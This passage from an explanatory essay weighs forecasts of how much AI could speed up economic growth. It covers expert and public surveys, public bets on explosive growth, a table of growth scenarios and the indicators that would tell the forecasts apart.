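Cunningham thinks forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues find that experts still disagree widely when they assume the same AI progress, so most of the dispute is about AI's economic effects. This is good evidence about the experts surveyed, but it doesn't show which of them understand those effects best.

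Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. In their model, the answers imply median growth of 5.3% in 2030, about twice the 2.5% that the public predicted when asked directly about growth in the other survey. Either people underestimate the growth their own expectations imply, or the model overestimates how quickly AI's abilities raise output.

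*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether, by the end of 2033, American output per person will rise at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen risk $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that it won't. At these odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. Moll and Ho could win even if growth reached 10% a year, so the bet tests only the most extreme forecasts.

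### Which forecasts would count as a discontinuity?

Small differences in growth rates have large effects if they last. The table shows what would happen if each rate continued for 15 years, although most of the forecasts do not predict that it will.

| Forecast or scenario | Annual growth | Output after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| United States without AI | 2.0% | 1.3 times |
| Median in the survey by Karger and colleagues | 2.5% | 1.4 times |
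| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's substantial scenario | 5.5% | 2.2 times |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | 16.6% | 10 times |
| Epoch AI's model, world output | 30% | 51 times |

The growth forecast by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel is too small to count as a discontinuity, and so is the median forecast in the survey. Growth of 3.5% or 4% would be a considerable improvement for the United States, but the country has grown that fast before.

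Anthropic's substantial scenario is a closer case. US growth would exceed the 4.7% reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. But if the United States produced a quarter of world output and other countries grew by 3%, world growth would be about 3.6%, well below its 4.9% average between 1950 and 1973.

In the extreme scenario, US growth meets the tests of size and speed. It would lift world growth to about 6.4% even if other countries gained nothing. But the scenario ends in 2030, so it does not show whether growth would last or spread. Moll's bet would not show this either, because a single exceptional year would settle it.

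Only the two forecasts based on nearly full automation would clearly pass all four tests, provided growth stayed high after the transition. In a bet described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett wins if world output exceeds its previous annual peak by 30% in any year before 2043. That would pass the test of size, but one such year would not show that the faster growth was lasting.

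### What would distinguish the forecasts?

Anthropic's scenarios should diverge in AI use before they diverge in output. In the model, the share of work done with AI rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to about 2%, 4% or 7% by the end of 2027, depending on the scenario, and to 4%, 12% or 30% by 2030. A share near 7% in 2027 would already exceed what Acemoglu assumed for a whole decade, but output would rise as much as the extreme scenario implies only if the gains on each task were also large.

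The most useful test for output will come when investment in data centres stops rising. If growth then falls back to about 2%, construction probably caused much of the boom. If output per hour grows by more than 3% a year for several years, faster than in the computer surge, the lowest forecasts will be hard to defend. Slow growth until 2030 would rule out the extreme scenario but not a later acceleration, because businesses may still be making the hidden investments behind the productivity J-curve.

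A fall in labour's share of income would be weaker evidence, because the share in American business had been falling since long before generative AI. It was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. The extreme scenario implies a drop of about 15 percentage points by 2030, on a somewhat different measure. A drop that large would be much harder to attribute to the old trend.

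Evidence of a lasting rise in growth would have to come from outside office work. If robots began to replace people in construction and care, or if AI sped up progress in medicine and energy as much as in software, fewer tasks would hold growth back. Faster growth in many more than 32 countries would show that the gains were spreading.
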